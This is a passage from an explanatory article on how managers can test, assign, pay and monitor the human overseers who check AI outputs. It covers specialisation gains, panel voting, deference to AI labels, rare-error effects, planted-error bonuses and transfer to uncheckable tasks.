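The Act doesn't specify how to measure an overseer's competence or how many errors a competent overseer should catch. A certificate from a short course might be enough to comply, even if its holder rarely notices a flawed output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats awareness of over-reliance and a proper understanding of the system as parts of effective oversight, but someone can understand over-reliance and still accept a wrong answer. Results from tests with planted errors would be stronger evidence of competence, though no article requires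 such tests. The rules apply to high-risk systems in use, so they generally won't cover people who rate outputs to train a model.

The Act's mention of authority and support agrees with research on what overseers need besides skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* points out that they need the relevant information in time, permission to intervene, and an intervention that works. They also need to understand how the particular system tends to fail, which a general hiring test can't measure. People are poor at watching passively for long periods, and targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs discourage careful checking. A manager who hires the top 10% of scorers and then pays them by the number of outputs they approve could lose much of the benefit of testing them.

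## Assigning overseers to tasks

A manager can let every overseer check whatever arrives next, or assign each one to a single type of task. The first arrangement handles shifts in workload better, because nobody sits idle while work of another type piles up. Specialists will catch more flaws if each overseer is much better at some types of task than others, which is less likely the more strongly skills at different types correlate.

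### What specialising gains

The psychologist Hubert Brogden worked out in 1959 how much an employer gains by placing people in the jobs that suit them. Johnson, Zeidner and Leaman (1992), in *Improving Classification Efficiency by Restructuring Army Job Families*, explain his result:

gain = R × √(1 − r) × f(m)

R is how well the tests predict performance, r is the average correlation between a person's predicted performance in different jobs, and f(m) grows with the number of jobs, m. With four jobs, f(m) is 1.03, the average of the highest of four independent draws from a standard bell curve. If the manager knew everyone's true skills, R would be 1 and r would be the true correlation ρ, so the gain over random placement would be 1.03 × √(1 − ρ) standard deviations.

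| True correlation between skills (ρ) | Gain if skills are known exactly | Gain with tests of reliability 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

If people's skills were known perfectly, the gain at a correlation of 0.8 would still be 45% of the gain for unrelated skills. The gain is smaller with real tests because placement relies on the differences between a person's own scores. At a correlation of 0.5, those differences have a reliability of only 0.43, which reduces the gain from 0.73 to 0.48 standard deviations (0.73 × √0.43). If the true correlations are between 0.25 and 0.6, as research on other abilities suggests, specialising would gain from 0.65 standard deviations at the lowest correlation to 0.40 at the highest.

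Large organisations have often gained less from matching people to jobs. Johnson and colleagues simulated recruits whose test scores had the same statistical properties as real ones, rejected the lowest-scoring quarter, and used the scores to place the rest as well as possible in 18 Army jobs. With the Army's existing scoring and job groups, placement raised predicted performance by only 0.09 standard deviations. Weighting the same tests better increased the gain to 0.21, and regrouping the jobs and adding 20 experimental tests increased it to 0.37.

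The formula also assumes that about equal numbers of people are strongest in each task type, which is unlikely in a small team. Suppose the manager needs one person for each type and has only Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, whose invented scores appeared earlier. The best arrangement puts Ana on code, Ben on mathematics, Dev on persuasion and Carla on factual claims. They would catch 58 of 80 flaws, while random placement would average 47.5. Ben's highest score is in persuasion, but moving Ben there would leave Dev with a task Dev is even worse at, and the total would fall to 56. So it is better to compare whole arrangements than to place people one at a time.

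### What the extra testing costs

To assign overseers, the manager needs a score for each person on each type of task. Four 30-item tests would take each person about four and a half hours at the pace of the programmers in Kaufman and Murali. Suppose that discrimination (d′) has a standard deviation of 0.40 across people, as it did for political headlines, and that an average overseer catches half of the flaws. A gain of 0.48 standard deviations would then raise the catch rate to about 58% without increasing false alarms.

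That gain justifies half a day of testing if the person will check outputs for a year. It may not for a two-week project, or for medical answers that take half an hour each to check. If the skills correlate at 0.9, the same testing raises the catch rate only to about 52%, and a single pool is the better choice. Even then, the manager should give the strongest overseers the outputs where a missed flaw would do the most harm.

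Shorter tests keep most of the benefit. The gain is about 0.38 with 15 items per task type and about 0.56 with 60. A manager could start with short tests and correct the placements as results from real work come in.

### When several overseers are better than one

Suppose three overseers are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will still be right only 80% of the time.

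AI judges are closer to the second case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The standard of truth was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli used a formula that converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

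Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Using models from different companies helped little, since each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies.

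Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent. This comparison probably overstates how independent people are, because a mistake that most people made would have counted as the right answer.

A panel can also do worse than its best member when the others are much weaker. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that groups reading spine images beat their best reader when the readers were similarly accurate, but not when their accuracy differed too much. Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* reports the same pattern in more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by over 140 doctors.

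Suppose three overseers make independent errors and decide by majority vote, and one of them is right 90% of the time. If the other two are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time, which is worse than the best overseer alone. If they are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time. Adding them improves accuracy only if they are each right more than 75% of the time.

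The manager needs to know who is best at each type of task, since the best overseer for code may not be the best for persuasion. Without that knowledge, taking a vote is safer than picking someone at random. A panel can even make up for a lack of specialists. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that pooled diagnoses from groups of non-specialists beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. However, a group costs more than one specialist, and a group of specialists might do better still. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* found that choosing people by a screening test produced modest gains, and that averaging several people's decisions added to them.

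Majority voting has a weakness when flaws are subtle. Suppose three overseers each catch 40% of flaws and raise false alarms on 10% of sound outputs, again with independent errors.

| Rule | Flaws caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 40% | 10% |
| At least two of three must flag | 35% | 3% |
| Any one of three can flag | 78% | 27% |

Requiring a majority of the panel to flag an output lowers the catch rate because each member is more likely to miss a flaw than to see it. If missed flaws are dangerous, one flag should be enough to send an output to a specialist. Panel members with different strengths, such as checking sources and checking reasoning, are less likely to miss the same flaws.

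### How the job affects what people catch

The same person can oversee work well or poorly depending on how it is presented to them. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 Greek teachers by showing them a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and asking what mark it deserved. The mark was always wrong. Teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in some cases and 2 in others, from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI system had.

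When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size.

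The teachers didn't need skill at finding errors, because the errors were already listed for them. They left harsh marks partly uncorrected out of deference, and a test of their subject knowledge would not have revealed this. The effect seemed larger among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain. Each teacher saw only one exercise, so the experiment can't show whether some people are consistently more deferential. A manager could try hiding where an output came from, or asking overseers for their own verdict before they see the AI's.

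Rare errors are also harder to catch. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. Targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Errors may be similarly rare in the output of a reliable AI system, so even someone who did very well on a hiring test where errors were common could miss a large share of them at work.

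### Paying for vigilance

People also have less reason to check carefully when the AI is nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, so an employer may rationally choose a less reliable system or accept occasional failures.

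Suppose a careful check takes effort that an overseer values at $1, and always finds any error. The employer pays only for outputs that turn out to be correct. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, checking raises the chance of payment by 10 percentage points, so the payment must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in a thousand, the payment must be at least $1,000.

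*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. These rules include more elaborate schemes, such as random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with colleagues.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying overseers a bonus for correcting them. If one output in 20 contains a planted error, a bonus of just over $20 makes it worthwhile to do a check that costs the overseer $1, however rare real errors are. The employer pays about $1 per output in bonuses. They suggest altering the AI's outputs to create the errors, or reusing real AI mistakes that people have already corrected. The scheme fails if overseers can recognise the planted errors. In their model, overseers must supply the right answer to earn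 the bonus. An employer who pays overseers just for flagging errors should make the bonus depend on false alarms too.

### When a person improves on the AI

An overseer who can overrule an AI may also make its results worse. The current evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI that AI agents update as new studies appear. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

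The team's earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. It suggests that whether combining people with AI helps depends on which is better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

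Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same procedure for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified 81% of birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help. They judged only about 55% of possibly fake hotel reviews correctly on their own and 69% with help, which was still less than the AI achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an overseer who improves the AI's results on code may worsen them on mathematics, and the manager should compare how the person, the AI and the two together perform on each type of task.

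People's mistakes in using AI advice also differ between settings. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people checking facts made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, yet still gave the prediction too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists also underweighted the AI's predictions, and they treated them as independent of their own information. For example, if a radiologist and an AI both detected the same shadow on a scan, this mistake would lead the radiologist to count it as two pieces of evidence. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance.

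Dividing a task between people and AI may improve results. Combinations that did so performed better in the 2026 meta-analysis, although other features of those experiments may explain the difference. A manager could let AI models check what they check reliably and reserve people for the outputs where AI tends to fail. An overseer who slightly lowers average performance could still be worth employing if they catch the rare error that would cause a disaster.

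### Monitoring overseers at work

Airports already monitor how well screeners detect rare threats. Many countries require a system that inserts fake images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage and notifies screeners immediately when they have found one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain.

Planted targets can improve performance as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Adding displays that always contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays, without a clear increase in false alarms. But in another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted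 targets were of that kind. Planting only wrong numbers in AI outputs might therefore do little to help overseers notice missing steps in an argument. The planted errors should cover every kind of flaw that matters, including omissions.

A workable routine is to plant an error in about one output in 20, tell overseers that this happens, and remove the errors before anyone uses the outputs. An overseer who checks 200 outputs a week would see about 40 planted errors a month. If they catch half, the standard error of their catch rate is about 8 percentage points. If the errors are split evenly across four task types, the standard error for each type is about 16 points, which is too large to act on. With three months of results, it falls to about 9. A manager with 20 overseers and four task types should also expect about two of the 80 monthly catch rates to be more than two standard errors too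 low by chance.

To calculate d′, the manager also needs to know how often each person rejects sound outputs (false alarms), so a second person should review a sample of the flags. Suppose someone's catch rate falls after they move from code to persuasion. If their false alarms fall too, they may be more reluctant to object, and telling them to flag more readily could be enough. If their false alarms stay the same or rise, they are worse at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. The manager should then give them a longer test and, if it confirms the problem, train them or move them back.

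The reasons overseers give for their judgments can reveal a problem before their scores do. An overseer working beyond their competence may run the same general checks on every output, repeat the AI's own explanation, or flag the right output for the wrong reason. How confident or active an overseer is tells you little about how well they are checking. Before their experiment with programmers, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described long exchanges in which the user mostly replied "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". Another stopped checking once the AI seemed to be doing a good job. Some realised only afterwards that they had not been paying attention.

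If all the overseers' results fall at once, the cause is more likely to be the work than the overseers. The manager should look first at workload, pay and how the outputs are presented, and check whether a new version of the AI makes subtler errors.

### Outputs that nobody can check

None of this monitoring works on outputs whose quality nobody can establish. Even planted errors test only whether overseers catch errors that someone else already understands. As Irving and Askell recognised, trust in an overseer's judgement of such outputs has to rest on that judgement transferring from tasks where someone can check it.

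Suppose the manager has tested people on all four task types, each test has a reliability of 0.60, and the true correlation between any two of the skills is 0.50. If skill at a new kind of task also has a true correlation of 0.50 with each of the four, people's total scores will correlate at 0.56 with their true skill at the new task. Scores on a single code test would correlate at only 0.39. The top 10% of total scorers would average about one standard deviation above other people at the new task, but roughly one in eight of them would be below average.

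Even the best of these people could be guessing if the outputs are too hard for everyone. A manager can look for warning signs by testing people on checkable outputs of increasing difficulty. If the best overseers' d′ falls towards zero as the difficulty rises, the manager has little reason to expect them to do well on even harder outputs.

The manager can also test transfer directly by leaving out one checkable task type, such as persuasion, and seeing whether people's scores on code, mathematics and factual claims predict who does well at it. If they do, that is some reason to think the scores would also predict performance on a task without known answers, though the flaws in that task's outputs may be unlike any in the tests.

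If the scores predict performance on the hidden task, it makes sense to choose people who did well on every task type, because a specialist's strength may not extend to the new type. Several of them should judge each output independently, although their agreement won't prove them right. Requiring the AI to break its work into parts that people can check would also help. If the scores don't predict performance on the hidden task, the manager has no basis for choosing one person's verdict over another's, and should treat these outputs as unchecked even after an overseer has approved them.
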